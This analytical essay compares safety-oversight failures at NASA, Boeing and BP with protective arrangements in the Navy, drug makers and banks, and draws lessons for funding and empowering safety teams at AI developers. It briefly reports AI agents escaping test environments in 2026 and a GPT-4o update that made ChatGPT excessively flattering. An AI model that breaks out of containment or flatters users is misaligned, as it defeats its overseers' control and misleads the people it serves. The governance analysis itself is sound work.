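NASA, Boeing and BP have all had fatal accidents that official investigators traced partly to budgets, deadlines and weak safety oversight. Those investigators could read internal documents and question managers, which outsiders can rarely do at an AI company. Their reports show how a decision about money can contribute to a technical failure several years later.

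### Columbia and the price of safety staff

The space shuttle Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and struck the left wing. On 1 February, as the shuttle returned to Earth, hot gas entered the damaged wing and Columbia broke up, killing its crew of seven.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA's organisational culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam. In the decade before the accident, the shuttle programme's budget lost about 40 per cent of its purchasing power, while NASA's budget as a whole lost 13 per cent. From 1994, the White House budget office made NASA cover the International Space Station's cost overruns from its human space flight budget. The shuttle was the only other large programme in that budget. Between 1993 and 2002, the shuttle workforce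 fell from about 30,000 people to 17,500.

The cuts also affected safety because each programme bought safety services from the safety organisation at one of NASA's centres, so a programme with less money could buy fewer of them. Tern's product manager has the same control over safety funding when the safety team counts as a product cost. A government review had warned in 1990 that NASA's safety offices got most of their funds from the activities they were supposed to oversee, but NASA did not centralise the money. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that this dependence weakened safety staff as independent advisers and limited their ability to report problems. NASA reformed the funding arrangement after the accident.

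NASA isn't funded by sales, so in accounting terms the whole agency is close to being a cost centre. Who did the safety checks and whose budget paid for them mattered more. At Johnson Space Center in Houston, one manager ran the centre's shuttle safety division, advised the shuttle programme on safety and organised, for headquarters, a pre-launch safety review that partly covered the manager's own work.

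NASA had also set a date, 19 February 2004, for launching a section of the space station called Node 2. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to it. Meeting the date would have taken ten flights in less than 16 months, and by December 2002 programme managers expected to be one or two months late. Senior managers told investigators there was no undue pressure. Employees disagreed, and the board found that the evidence supported them.

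Foam had broken off the same part of the tank before. When it happened again in October 2002, managers for the first time did not classify the loss as an "in-flight anomaly". They set the deadline for an explanation after the next flight, then postponed it until after Columbia's flight as well.

While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked three times for pictures of the wing, and managers declined to get them. The managers asked one team to show a "mandatory need" for the pictures, which it could hardly do without seeing the damage. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, was also due to manage the next launch, and most of her questions about the foam concerned that launch. The accident investigation board wrote that safety representatives at the meetings "simply listened and concurred".

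NASA's engineers had to prove that Columbia was unsafe, although managers should have had to show that it was safe. OpenAI's testers may have been in a similar position when their tests of GPT-6 Astra were inconclusive.

The board documented how NASA funded safety, how closely managers watched the Node 2 date and how little the safety staff said. It attributed the safety organisation's weak voice to its lack of capability and resources independent of the programme. It concluded that schedule pressure and shrinking resources had gradually led managers and engineers to miss signs of danger. The board was more cautious about the effect of the Node 2 date, writing that it "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled the foam decisions.

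Some of its evidence suggests otherwise. In the summer of 2002, with the same deadline, budget and safety offices, NASA grounded every shuttle after finding technical problems on one of them. So the pressure did not stop managers from grounding the fleet over a problem they considered serious. It probably did more damage when they had already decided a problem was minor.

Experts at the time disagreed about how dangerous the cuts were. A 1994 review found that the early savings came mainly from greater efficiency. In May 1995, NASA's safety advisory panel criticised a report that recommended less oversight, writing that its view of the shuttle as mature "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps". That August, José Garcia, a senior engineer at Kennedy Space Center, warned President Clinton that removing checks to save money threatened the safety of shuttle crews. In 1996,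 however, the safety panel concluded that streamlining the programme had not created unacceptable risks. In 1999, another team found that the desire to reduce costs was eroding the programme's ability to manage risk. NASA's leaders did not set their own budget, and analysts quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *A harsh critique of NASA's culture* put part of the blame on Congress and the White House.

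### How Challenger's warning signs became normal

On 28 January 1986, the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing seven people. Hot gas had escaped past the rubber O-ring meant to seal a joint in a booster rocket.

The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster motors, recommended a delay because of the cold. Lawrence Mulloy, a NASA manager, asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then talked privately, and a senior vice-president told them to take off their engineering hats and put on their management hats. The managers voted without the engineers and approved the launch. Nobody had thought to include safety staff in the call with NASA.

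Diane Vaughan, a sociologist, studied the records in detail for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and found that managers had largely followed NASA's rules and had not knowingly traded the crew's safety for money or time. She disagreed that the contractor had risked lives to please its customer, and called the process that misled the managers the "normalisation of deviance".

The shuttle's design did not allow hot gas to erode the O-rings at all. When slight erosion occurred, engineers studied the damage, decided the joint could tolerate it and let the shuttle fly again. They then compared worse damage with the damage they had already accepted, and each safe landing seemed to confirm their judgement. The board found the same pattern in the records on foam loss, which NASA came to call "in-family", meaning within its experience.

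The earlier safe landings were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. Before Columbia's last flight, NASA knew of four times that foam had come off the same part of the tank without the loss of a shuttle. Even if each loss of foam had a one in seven chance of destroying the shuttle, four in a row would be harmless 54 per cent of the time.

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated Challenger, compared flying with known faults to Russian roulette. The board replied that the comparison works only in hindsight, because someone playing Russian roulette knows that the next shot could kill, whereas NASA's managers thought they were dealing with a maintenance problem.

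According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a volume of NASA history, Vaughan largely wrote the chapter of the Columbia report that compares the two accidents. The board's agreement with her book is therefore better treated as part of the same argument than as an independent finding. The argument still rests on records that other people can check, such as those showing that NASA lowered its official ratings of both problems.

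Vaughan's explanation is compatible with money having played a part. Because NASA had rated both problems as minor, it had not paid for enough tests of how O-rings behave in the cold or how foam strikes affect a wing. When money is short, organisations spend it on problems that people already take seriously. A safety team with its own budget could have tested a problem that the rest of NASA considered minor.

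OpenAI reacted quite differently to its agents' escapes in 2026, halting training after both the July and September incidents. It will be harder to keep doing that if there are several more escapes and none causes much harm.

### The 737 MAX and the cost of extra training

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed less than five months apart. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 157, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). In both cases, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor.

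Boeing was in a hurry to compete with a more efficient Airbus model, so it updated the 737, a design from the 1960s, instead of developing a new aircraft. The MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, and Boeing added MCAS to compensate. Boeing also wanted pilots of older 737s to fly the MAX without simulator training, and had agreed to give Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if Southwest's pilots needed it. An engineer who argued that pilots should practise for an MCAS failure would therefore have been proposing something obviously expensive.

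A Boeing test pilot once took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, while official guidance assumed pilots would take four. Boeing did not share this result with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. Congressional investigators later criticised Boeing's assumptions about pilots' response times, Business Jet Traveler reported.

Congress's main account of the crashes is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020) reports that it blames failures by Boeing's engineers, deception by the company and errors by the regulator. JURIST lists production pressure among the five main factors it takes from the report. The committee's Democratic majority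 staff wrote the report, so it has less claim to independence than the Columbia report. Boeing responded that it had learned hard lessons from the accidents and its own mistakes.

"Conflicted representation" is another of the five factors. The FAA lets some Boeing employees check aircraft on its behalf, although Boeing pays them. Their position resembles that of NASA's safety staff, except that they are supposed to act for a government agency to protect the public. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of respondents said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

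An expert panel set up at the request of Congress examined Boeing's safety systems after the crashes and reported in February 2024. It found that changing who managed these employees had made retaliation against them harder but still possible, particularly through pay and layoff decisions. *How to fix Boeing, according to a former Airbus technology chief* (Eremenko, 2024) reports that the panel also observed "a disconnect" between senior management and other staff on safety culture. A formally independent reporting line may offer employees little protection if someone in the business still influences their salaries.

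Many commentators go further and say that Boeing declined because finance took over from engineering. Eremenko argues that the company spent two decades shifting its focus from engineering towards business results. He quotes Harry Stonecipher, Boeing's chief executive in the early 2000s, who said he had intended the company to be "run like a business rather than a great engineering firm".

The quotation is good evidence of what Stonecipher wanted, but he had left years before Boeing launched the MAX. The quotation also doesn't show how Boeing kept its accounts. Engineering may well have been a cost centre, as it is in many companies, but the quotation supports only the looser claim that executives gave it less importance. Eremenko's view deserves some weight because he has run technology at an aircraft maker, though it was Boeing's main rival.

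Boeing's engineers also made serious mistakes. Eremenko points out that they convinced themselves and the FAA that MCAS was not critical to safety, which made it easier to accept a design that could fail if one sensor did. Giving engineers more power would not have corrected that mistake unless one of them had questioned it.

### Texas City and the wrong measure of safety

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit that raises the octane of petrol. They overfilled a tower, and the excess liquid overfilled a drum and shot out of its stack in what the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2025) describes as a geyser. The liquid exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

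The stack released vapour into the open air, whereas a flare would have burned it off safely. In 2002, BP had considered connecting the unit to a flare but chose a cheaper option.

The evidence of a damaging budget cut is more direct at BP than at Boeing. After BP acquired the Texas City refinery in its merger with Amoco, a senior BP official ordered a 25 per cent cut in fixed spending at the company's refineries, according to EHS Today's *CSB*. The Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal probe cites budget cuts for BP plant blast* reports that Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the Chemical Safety Board, said the cut had harmed maintenance and infrastructure at Texas City. From 2002, BP's audits and studies found serious problems there, including too little preventive maintenance and training. Merritt said executives in London had seen these findings but that BP's response was "too little and too late".

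BP agreed that the accident was preventable but disputed that budget cuts had harmed safety. Its own investigation had not named funding as a root cause. BP and the Chemical Safety Board may partly have been answering different questions. Operator mistakes and faulty instruments explain why the tower overfilled, but asking why nobody had repaired the instruments leads to maintenance budgets. The Board's claim that the cuts left the refinery vulnerable is well supported, but it is still a judgement, because the Board could not test what would have happened with a larger budget.

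Of the three cases, maintenance is the closest to a literal cost centre, since a refinery earns its revenue from fuel. A manager who cuts maintenance can report the saving this year, while the equipment may take several years to fail. Cutting a refinery's inspection by 25 per cent is far more dangerous than cutting its office spending by the same share, even though a uniform cut looks fair.

BP measured safety, but it focused on personal safety (accidents such as falls and cuts) when it should have focused on process safety (fires, explosions and leaks). The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), led by the former secretary of state James Baker, found that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence that its processes were safe, as Izundu reported. BP had formed and paid for the panel at the Chemical Safety Board's urging. *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt, Chairman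 and CEO, U.S. Chemical Safety Board* nevertheless called the panel's work thorough and independent. A panel paid by BP also had little reason to exaggerate BP's faults.

Suppose a refinery cuts its injuries from 20 to 10 a year while neglect doubles the yearly chance of an explosion from one in 60 to one in 30. The injury figures improve immediately, but the chance of going five years without an explosion falls only from 92 to 84 per cent. The manager will probably receive safety bonuses for all five years even though the refinery has become more dangerous.

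This is the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom describe, except that here both tasks are safety work. An AI company could make a similar mistake by tracking how often its model refuses harmful requests from customers. That rate could improve every month while the company's own agents became more likely to break out of a test environment.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) blamed failings "at all levels of the BP Corporation". It wanted the government to make refineries and chemical plants evaluate how mergers, reorganisations, downsizing and budget cuts would affect safety. An AI developer could do the same before breaking up a safety team, by listing the tests the team runs and naming who will take over each one.

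A risk evaluation helps only if someone acts on it. In October 2002, NASA's shuttle programme predicted that moving some of Boeing's analysts from California to Houston would increase risk, because few experienced engineers were willing to relocate. It planned extra training but did not complete it. Three months later, the Houston analysts used a computer model to assess the damage to Columbia, although the foam that hit the shuttle was 400 times larger than the debris the model was meant for. Nobody asked the California team for help.

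### Drifting towards an accident

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, offered a way to combine the budget explanation with Vaughan's in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured an organisation working within three limits: the points beyond which it goes bankrupt, its staff have more work than they can handle, or it has accidents. Managers try to stay well away from bankruptcy, and staff look for easier ways to do their jobs. Both habits tend to move the organisation towards accidents.

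Managers and staff notice the first two limits every week, in the accounts and in their working hours, but they may not find the third until they cross it. Budget cuts can push an organisation towards that limit without anyone deciding that money matters more than lives. Normalisation helps to explain why nobody notices the organisation moving.

The larger invented AI company could drift in this way. It tests one model for four weeks, the next for three, then two, then one, because each launch goes well and the last week of testing never seems to find much. By the earlier formula, the chance of failure rises from 3.0 per cent at the first launch to 7.4 per cent at the fourth, but there is still an 81 per cent chance that all four go well. If they do, the product manager could sincerely say that experience had shown one week to be enough.

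Rasmussen's model can't predict how quickly an organisation will drift, and someone who knows that an accident happened can describe almost any series of decisions as drift towards it. The model includes pressure in the other direction, such as safety campaigns, but doesn't establish how much is enough. Its practical advice, to compare this year's practice with the original standard and not just with last year's, is still sensible.

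### The missing safe organisations

Investigators study organisations that had disasters, so they can't tell how often organisations with the same arrangements avoid them. Suppose 100 companies run dangerous operations, five have accidents, and investigators find that three of those five paid their safety staff from the budgets of the projects the staff checked. Paying safety staff this way may make accidents more likely, or it may be just as common among the 95 companies that had no accident.

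| Invented figures | Companies | Accidents | Accident rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **If the arrangement is common** | | | |
| Project pays for safety staff | 60 | 3 | 5% |
| Head office pays | 40 | 2 | 5% |
| **If the arrangement is rare** | | | |
| Project pays for safety staff | 20 | 3 | 15% |
| Head office pays | 80 | 2 | 2.5% |

The investigators' five reports are not enough to tell whether the arrangement is linked to accidents, because that depends on how common it is among the 95 companies they never visited. It makes no difference to the accident rate if it is common among those companies, but goes with six times as many accidents if it is rare.

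Cost-cutting and tight deadlines are normal in business, so finding them before an accident does not by itself show that they caused it. Airbus presumably had deadlines too, as Boeing did. Investigators also know that an accident followed, so an email that worried nobody at the time can look like an obvious warning.

The shuttle's own record is also hard to interpret. NASA flew 87 missions safely between the return to flight after Challenger and the loss of Columbia, while its safety offices still depended on programmes for money. Those flights are weak evidence for the arrangement, because even a shuttle with 98 per cent reliability would have an even chance of being lost within 34 flights, as Congress's Office of Technology Assessment calculated in 1989. The shuttle's record of two losses in 113 flights is close to that failure rate, but two accidents are too few to show how much the funding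 arrangement contributed.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board partly answered this objection by comparing NASA with organisations that had better records, including the US Navy's submarine programmes. Those organisations differed from NASA in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of who pays safety staff. But it shows that organisations can do dangerous work without making safety staff depend on the programme they check.

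The reports are better evidence of how such dependence can do harm than of how often it does. Frontier developers could help establish how often by recording the same details for every launch, including those that go well: how long testing lasted, what it was supposed to cover, who objected and what happened next. They launch far more often than NASA did, so they might have enough records for useful comparisons within a few years.

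## How other industries give safety staff their own money and authority

After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, NASA created a group of experts whose pay does not come from the programmes they check. The US Navy, drug manufacturers and large banks protect their checkers in other ways. All four have written rules on who holds which powers.

### NASA's separately funded experts

NASA runs its projects through two chains of command, which its governance handbook describes (NASA 2020, amended December 2023). One is responsible for cost, schedule and results. The other, called technical authority, covers engineering, safety and health. Programmes do not fund the people who hold technical authority.

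Both chains end with the head of NASA, the Administrator, who delegates authority over engineering and safety through senior officials to the directors of the agency's field centres. Selected staff at each centre then receive some of this authority. According to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, when an engineer holds this authority on a project, the centre's engineering managers, not the project's, sign the engineer's performance appraisal. The engineer also sits on the boards that approve changes to the project, and so hears about them early.

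At NASA, a project manager must ask the technical authority for a waiver to depart from a technical requirement. But the manager is still responsible for the project's safety, and the experts have no general veto over a launch. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process* (2007), a set of training slides, mentions that safety staff also have some powers to "suspend work".

At NASA, anyone who thinks a decision is badly wrong can file a formal dissent. The two sides write down the facts they agree on and present their positions together to the next level of management. If that doesn't settle the dispute, it rises level by level through both chains of command, and NASA's *General FAQs* confirm that it can reach the Administrator. A manager who overrules someone has to explain the reasons to that person and to the managers above.

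The procedure favours people who already have good evidence, because a dissent needs a clear rationale and can't rest on "vague or unyielding opposition". The testers who thought GPT-4o felt slightly "off" might have struggled to file one. The final decision also belongs to an Administrator who has to answer to Congress for late missions, so the conflict between safety and schedule remains, but at the top of the agency and with a written record.

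NASA has had to keep working to keep the money separate. NASA's *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018) records that senior managers reviewed the requirement for independent funding in 2018, fifteen years after the Columbia accident. According to NASA's *Technical Authority BSA Implementation Plan Decision Memo* (2018), they then approved a plan to define the minimum core of experts who needed such funding, look for gaps and excess, and correct documents that didn't match the agency's practice.

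The size of that core matters. Suppose Tern's central budget paid for the six testers needed for every launch, at $2.4 million a year, and the assistant's manager paid for the other 14 members of the safety team. Nobody in the product team could cut the launch tests, but the manager could still save up to $5.6 million by cutting the rest of the safety team.

### Three people who can stop a submarine

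The Navy set up its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, in 1963, two months after the submarine Thresher sank with 129 people aboard. The best short account of how it works is *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), testimony to Congress by the officer then in charge of its technical requirements. SUBSAFE covers only keeping water out of a submarine and getting it back to the surface if water gets in. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor.

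Before a new or overhauled submarine goes on sea trials, the programme manager, who is responsible for its cost and schedule, presents the evidence for its safety to a senior certifying official. Representatives of the Navy's technical authority and its submarine safety office must attend and agree with the presentation. The programme manager or either representative can stop the process until the problem is resolved. Only a specialist with formal authority over the subject, not the programme manager, can approve a departure from a technical standard.

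Workers sign for each weld, part and test, and the Navy keeps the evidence for the life of the submarine. Sullivan explained that if a record is missing, the Navy can't certify the work, however skilled the worker or good the result. The safety office therefore never has to prove that a joint is bad, whereas the engineers who wanted pictures of Columbia's wing had to prove there was a problem.

Thresher's last stay in a shipyard shows why the Navy wanted such a rule. The yard tested brazed pipe joints only when doing so would not delay the vessel, and it tested 145 of about 3,000. Fourteen per cent of the tested joints were substandard, which suggests that there were more than 400 bad joints in all.

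The safety office is less independent than the three-way arrangement implies. In 2003 it belonged to the Undersea Warfare Directorate, whose head was also the certifying official for overhauled submarines. Sullivan explained in detail who signs but did not mention who funds the office. Congress has since addressed funding in a different part of the process, through a section of the U.S. Code on new classes of ship. It requires the Navy's senior technical authority to certify that prototypes of critical systems have passed realistic tests, and the Secretary to determine that the plans for maturing the technology are fully funded.

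Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, or one every three years. In the next 40 years it lost one, the Scorpion, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. Such a large fall is very unlikely to be luck, but some of it probably came from better submarines and training, and nobody can separate those from the effect of certification.

Reviews of SUBSAFE in the mid-1980s found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success" and staff who had begun to treat hard requirements as goals. This loss of rigour resembles the drift that Rasmussen described, except that the Navy went looking for it before any certified submarine had sunk. The Navy set up the separate safety office in 1985, 22 years after SUBSAFE began.

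Sullivan mentioned another protection that is not in any rule. Many of the designers and senior managers responsible for a submarine are aboard during its sea trials. If it failed, they would bear far more of the harm than the fifth in the earlier example.

### The unit that can reject a batch

Companies that make drugs for the US market must have a quality control unit. *Responsibilities of quality control unit*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, gives the unit authority to approve or reject every ingredient, container, label and finished drug, including those a contractor made. The unit also approves or rejects the procedures that affect a drug's strength and purity, and it must have access to adequate laboratories. The company must put the unit's responsibilities in writing and follow them.

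Of the four arrangements, this one gives safety staff the clearest right to say no. If the unit rejects a batch, the rule provides no appeal to the production manager or the chief executive. But the rule does not protect the unit from either of them. The company chooses the unit's head, sets their pay and can dismiss them, and senior managers decide how much to spend on testing.

The regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), has tried to fill some of the gaps with non-binding guidance. In *Quality Systems Approach to Pharmaceutical CGMP Regulations* (2006), the FDA asks senior managers to provide enough resources and expects the quality unit to remain independent of manufacturing. It allows one person to do both manufacturing and quality work in very limited circumstances, and then recommends that another qualified person periodically review the work.

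Inspectors can check whether a company respects the quality unit's authority, because every batch has a record of who released it. In one finding reproduced by FDAnews, someone outside the quality unit had reviewed the manufacturing records for a batch of lidocaine cream and released it, and the company's written procedure left out the unit's power to reject batches. Outsiders can't make the same check on AI developers, because no frontier developer publishes who signed off on each model release.

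A drug factory's quality unit can keep rejecting bad batches, but somebody else decides whether to replace the machine that makes them. An FDA document describes recall and defect rates as unacceptably high, and blames many shortages of critical drugs on outdated equipment, ageing factories running at full capacity and poor quality management. If patients need the drug, each rejection also leaves less of it for them, which the unit can't ignore.

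### Bank risk officers and their boards

A large bank's chief risk officer watches for loans, trades and other activities that could cause serious losses. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued standards for the job after the 2008 financial crisis. Under these standards (OCC, 2023), the board of directors or its risk committee approves the chief risk officer's appointment, removal and annual pay. The officer ranks one level below the chief executive and has unrestricted access to the board. No executive of a "front line unit" may oversee the risk staff.

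The OCC's definition of a front line unit covers any unit that is responsible for risks and tries to generate revenue or reduce expenses, as well as many that support such units. If an AI developer used the same definition, its product teams would clearly be front line. Its research department probably would be too, since it creates the models that the company sells. In that case, OpenAI could not put its safety teams under a vice-president of research.

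The standards also cover disagreements about material risks. If the risk staff's assessment differs from a business unit's, they should tell the chief executive and the board. If it differs from the chief executive's, they should tell the board. Under the Federal Reserve's *Risk-management and risk committee requirements* (2023), the chief risk officer must report directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee, and the officer's pay must be consistent with assessing risks objectively.

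Bank risk officers get less explicit power over individual decisions than drug quality units do. They help to set limits that the bank's businesses must follow, but the rules don't give them a general right to veto a loan or a new product, or a protected budget. Risk managers are supposed to maintain the staff they need, but that requirement is of little help if the bank won't fund those staff.

| | Who pays | Who appoints and dismisses | What safety staff can block | How a disagreement ends |
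|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA technical authority | Central funds, not the programme | Authority comes from the Administrator; centre managers appraise | Departures from technical requirements | Rises through both chains, if necessary to the Administrator |
| Navy SUBSAFE | Not described by Sullivan | The Navy's ship engineering command grants technical authority | Certification for sea | The certificate waits until the issue is resolved |
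| Drug quality unit | The company | The company | Any ingredient, batch or procedure | The unit's rejection stands |
| Bank chief risk officer | The bank, with no separate budget required | The board approves appointment, removal and pay | Activity beyond the agreed limits | The board hears both views |

None of the four clearly combines separate money, a protected post and the right to stop work, so a company can weaken safety staff without breaking the rule that protects them. For example, a bank can leave its risk department short of people even though it can't quietly dismiss the risk chief. A drug company can't ship a rejected batch, but it can look for a quality head who rejects fewer batches.

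### Wells Fargo's two risk departments

Wells Fargo had a chief risk officer at head office while branch staff were opening accounts that customers had not asked for. The bank dismissed about 5,300 employees over such practices between 2011 and 2016. Its independent directors published their *Sales Practices Investigation Report* in April 2017.

Wells Fargo gave its businesses unusual independence, and its branch business, the Community Bank, had its own risk staff in addition to those at head office. Their head reported to the executive who ran the Community Bank and was responsible for its sales. The chief risk officer at head office had little authority over the Community Bank's risk staff and depended heavily on what the business chose to share.

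The directors received badly incomplete information. In May 2015, a board committee heard that the bank had dismissed 230 people, about 4 per cent of the eventual total. Directors learned the full figure only when regulators announced a settlement in September 2016. The bank later moved much of its risk staff under central control.

The directors put most of the blame on aggressive sales goals and the managers who enforced them, so the reporting line helps to explain why the problem lasted but not why it began. They were also investigating a failure that happened under their own oversight, which gave them some reason to emphasise what managers had kept from them. The case is still a fair warning for a developer whose safety staff report to a product or research chief rather than to a more senior safety officer, because that officer may learn only what the chief passes on.

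### Do strong risk officers make banks safer?

In banking, researchers can compare firms that failed with firms that didn't, which accident reports don't allow. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied more than 70 large US bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010. They scored the strength of each company's risk management based on whether it had a chief risk officer, whether that person was a senior executive and among the five best paid, how their pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was.

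Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, better profits and better share returns during it. They also had lower "tail risk", which Ellul and Yerramilli measured as the average fall in a bank's shares on its worst 5 per cent of trading days. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year went with lower tail risk in the next.

Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid (2012) examined who banks' chief risk officers reported to in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*. Banks where the officer reported to the board had significantly better share returns and return on equity in 2007 and 2008 than banks where the officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. Most banks were losing value, so better returns usually meant smaller losses. Ordinary measures of good governance, such as having more independent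 directors, mostly had no such link, and some went with worse results.

Banks with strong risk officers may lose less because cautious banks are more likely to appoint them. Suppose risk officers have no effect on losses, and that in a crisis 50 cautious banks lose 2 per cent of their loans and 50 bold ones lose 6 per cent. If 40 of the cautious banks and 10 of the bold ones have a strong risk officer, the banks with strong officers will still lose less on average, at 2.8 per cent compared with 5.2 per cent for the others.

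Some banks appointed chief risk officers and formed board risk committees before they had to. KeyCorp, a regional bank in Cleveland, had both for several years before the Federal Reserve's rule, according to Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer*.

Ellul and Yerramilli partly dealt with the problem by comparing each bank with itself over time, which controls for any caution that stays constant. This method can't control for a bank becoming more cautious at the same time as it strengthens the risk officer's position, as when a new chief executive both promotes the risk chief and sells the riskiest assets. Aebi and colleagues had only one crisis to study, so their result is more open to the objection. The two studies make it reasonably likely that an independent risk officer helps, but they don't show how much.

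They also measure harm to the banks themselves. A risk officer who stops a bad loan protects the shareholders' money, and the benefit appears in the share price. If a safety team stops a model from helping someone make a pathogen, most of the benefit goes to people outside the company. A chief executive who would welcome a strong risk officer might therefore be much less keen on a strong safety team.

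A bank can be required to have a chief risk officer and still go without one. Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022 and failed in March 2023. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) later noted that the Federal Reserve's review had found failures of governance and risk management at the bank.

### What AI developers lack

Two competent laboratories that test the same batch of tablets against its specification for strength and purity should normally agree, so a drug company's quality unit can reject a batch without much argument. Karnofsky (2024) points out in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that the risks of AI are both broader and vaguer. Nuclear regulators can concentrate on accidents that damage a reactor's core, but someone judging whether a model could help to make a biological weapon has to ask which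 weapons, which users and how much help, and has to do so mostly for models that don't exist yet.

Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, thinks that settled standards could take decades. He recommends that companies publish rough safety rules early and keep improving them, as they do with products. On this view, critics would do better to ask how often a company revises its rules and whether it resolves the questions it left open than to complain that the rules lack rigour. This is sensible, but revisions can also weaken a rule, and a company is most likely to weaken one when it becomes expensive.

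In 2024 he could write that there were no incidents to study. By the end of 2026, developers had several cases of agents breaking out of test environments, and they could begin to base containment standards on them. They have much less evidence for setting standards on biological weapons.

Older industries can also lack a settled safety standard. NASA's handbook describes a need to define "how safe is safe enough", more than 60 years after the agency began flying people. NASA's technical authority still works because its experts can question a waiver without having a number for acceptable risk.

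A bigger difference is that each batch of a drug should be the same as the last, while an AI developer releases a new model because it is different. The quality unit mostly checks that the factory has followed an approved recipe. Deciding whether to release a new model is closer to approving a new drug, which is the FDA's job, not the drugmaker's. The closest AI equivalent to the quality unit would be someone who checks that the model on sale is the one that passed the tests.

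Reviewing every version of a model is difficult when a developer can change it every week. If a full review takes four weeks and one team does the reviews in turn, it can cover 13 of the year's 52 versions. Drug makers sort their changes. The FDA has to approve certain major ones in advance, and the company's own quality system can handle many of the rest. AI developers could do the same, but they are worse at telling which changes are major. For example, the GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering had looked routine.

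The last difference is the consequence a company faces for ignoring its safety staff. A drug company that ships a batch without approval breaks the law, and a bank needs a licence and has supervisors who read its records. If an AI developer gave its safety chief the same rights in a policy document, it could remove those rights in the next version, as Anthropic removed its promise to pause.

Supervision also has limits, and American regulators are loosening it for banks. OCC (2025) proposed applying the regulator's standards only to banks with at least $700 billion in assets, up from $50 billion. That would reduce the number of organisations covered from 31 to five, according to Mondaq's *OCC Proposes Higher Threshold For Applying Heightened Standards*. The threshold was still $50 billion in late August 2026. Under a separate rule that took effect in November, regulators judge whether a practice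 is unsafe mainly by material harm to the bank's finances (Mondaq, *OCC And FDIC Redefine “Unsafe Or Unsound Practices”*, 2026). An AI supervisor that copied this test would overlook most of the harm that developers cause to others.

### What they could copy anyway

A developer can give its safety team money and chips that product and research managers can't reallocate, even without an agreed measure of how dangerous the next model will be. NASA's experience suggests starting with funding for the tests that every launch needs and checking each year that the money still comes from the source the rules require. The team would still have to ask for more when it found something unexpected.

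AI developers could adopt protected appointment just as easily. OpenAI's leadership now chooses the company's Safety Advisory Group. Under a rule like the OCC's, the board would have to approve the appointment, removal and pay of whoever led the safety work. This wouldn't guarantee a brave safety chief, and directors who trust the chief executive might approve whatever they were asked to. But a chief executive who wanted to remove the safety chief after a difficult launch would first have to explain why to the board.

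The banks' rule on disagreement may be the easiest for AI developers to copy. If the safety chief thought a model was too dangerous to release and the chief executive disagreed, the safety chief would have to tell the board. Nobody would need to define "too dangerous" beforehand, and the safety chief would not have to decide whether the dispute was serious enough to take to the board. Because the report would be required, the safety chief would not look disloyal for making it, as they would if they went to the board voluntarily.

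Developers could also borrow the Navy's treatment of missing evidence. They can't yet specify a safe model, but they can require a signed record of each mandatory test on the version that will ship. OpenAI's dangerous-capability results for o1 came from a near-final version. Under a SUBSAFE-like rule, someone with technical authority would have had to approve and sign an exception for that.

A right to stop a release is harder to transfer to AI developers. In drug manufacture, the specification limits the quality unit as well as the company, because the unit has no good reason to reject a batch that meets it. An AI safety chief with the same power would rely largely on judgement and could keep asking for more tests. SUBSAFE suggests a partial solution in which the right is strong but narrow. A developer might let its safety chief block a release over containment or biological weapons but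 only advise on everything else.

### What independence costs

The most visible drawback of independent review is delay, and whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much testing the company already does. The larger invented company loses $20 million for each week it waits, so a reviewer who adds two weeks to a launch costs it $40 million. If the product manager would have tested for only 1.4 weeks, the extra time removes about $150 million of expected harm. If the company was already testing for 6.7 weeks, the extra time removes about $30 million, slightly less than the delay costs.

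Rules that protect safety staff also tend to multiply. According to Mondaq, the OCC justified narrowing its standards partly by citing their "extreme prescriptiveness". The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Joint Statement* on submarines describes the Navy's technical and logistics requirements as "overly cumbersome" and as one reason new suppliers stay away, though that complaint covers much more than SUBSAFE. Long checklists can be dangerous as well as slow, because people who think half the items are pointless may stop reading the other half carefully. SUBSAFE's narrow scope probably helps, because everyone can see how each record relates to keeping water out of the submarine.

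A separate safety department can also lose touch with the work. NASA addresses this by putting its independently funded engineers on the project's own boards, and the FDA wants quality staff to take part in manufacturing activities such as investigating faults.

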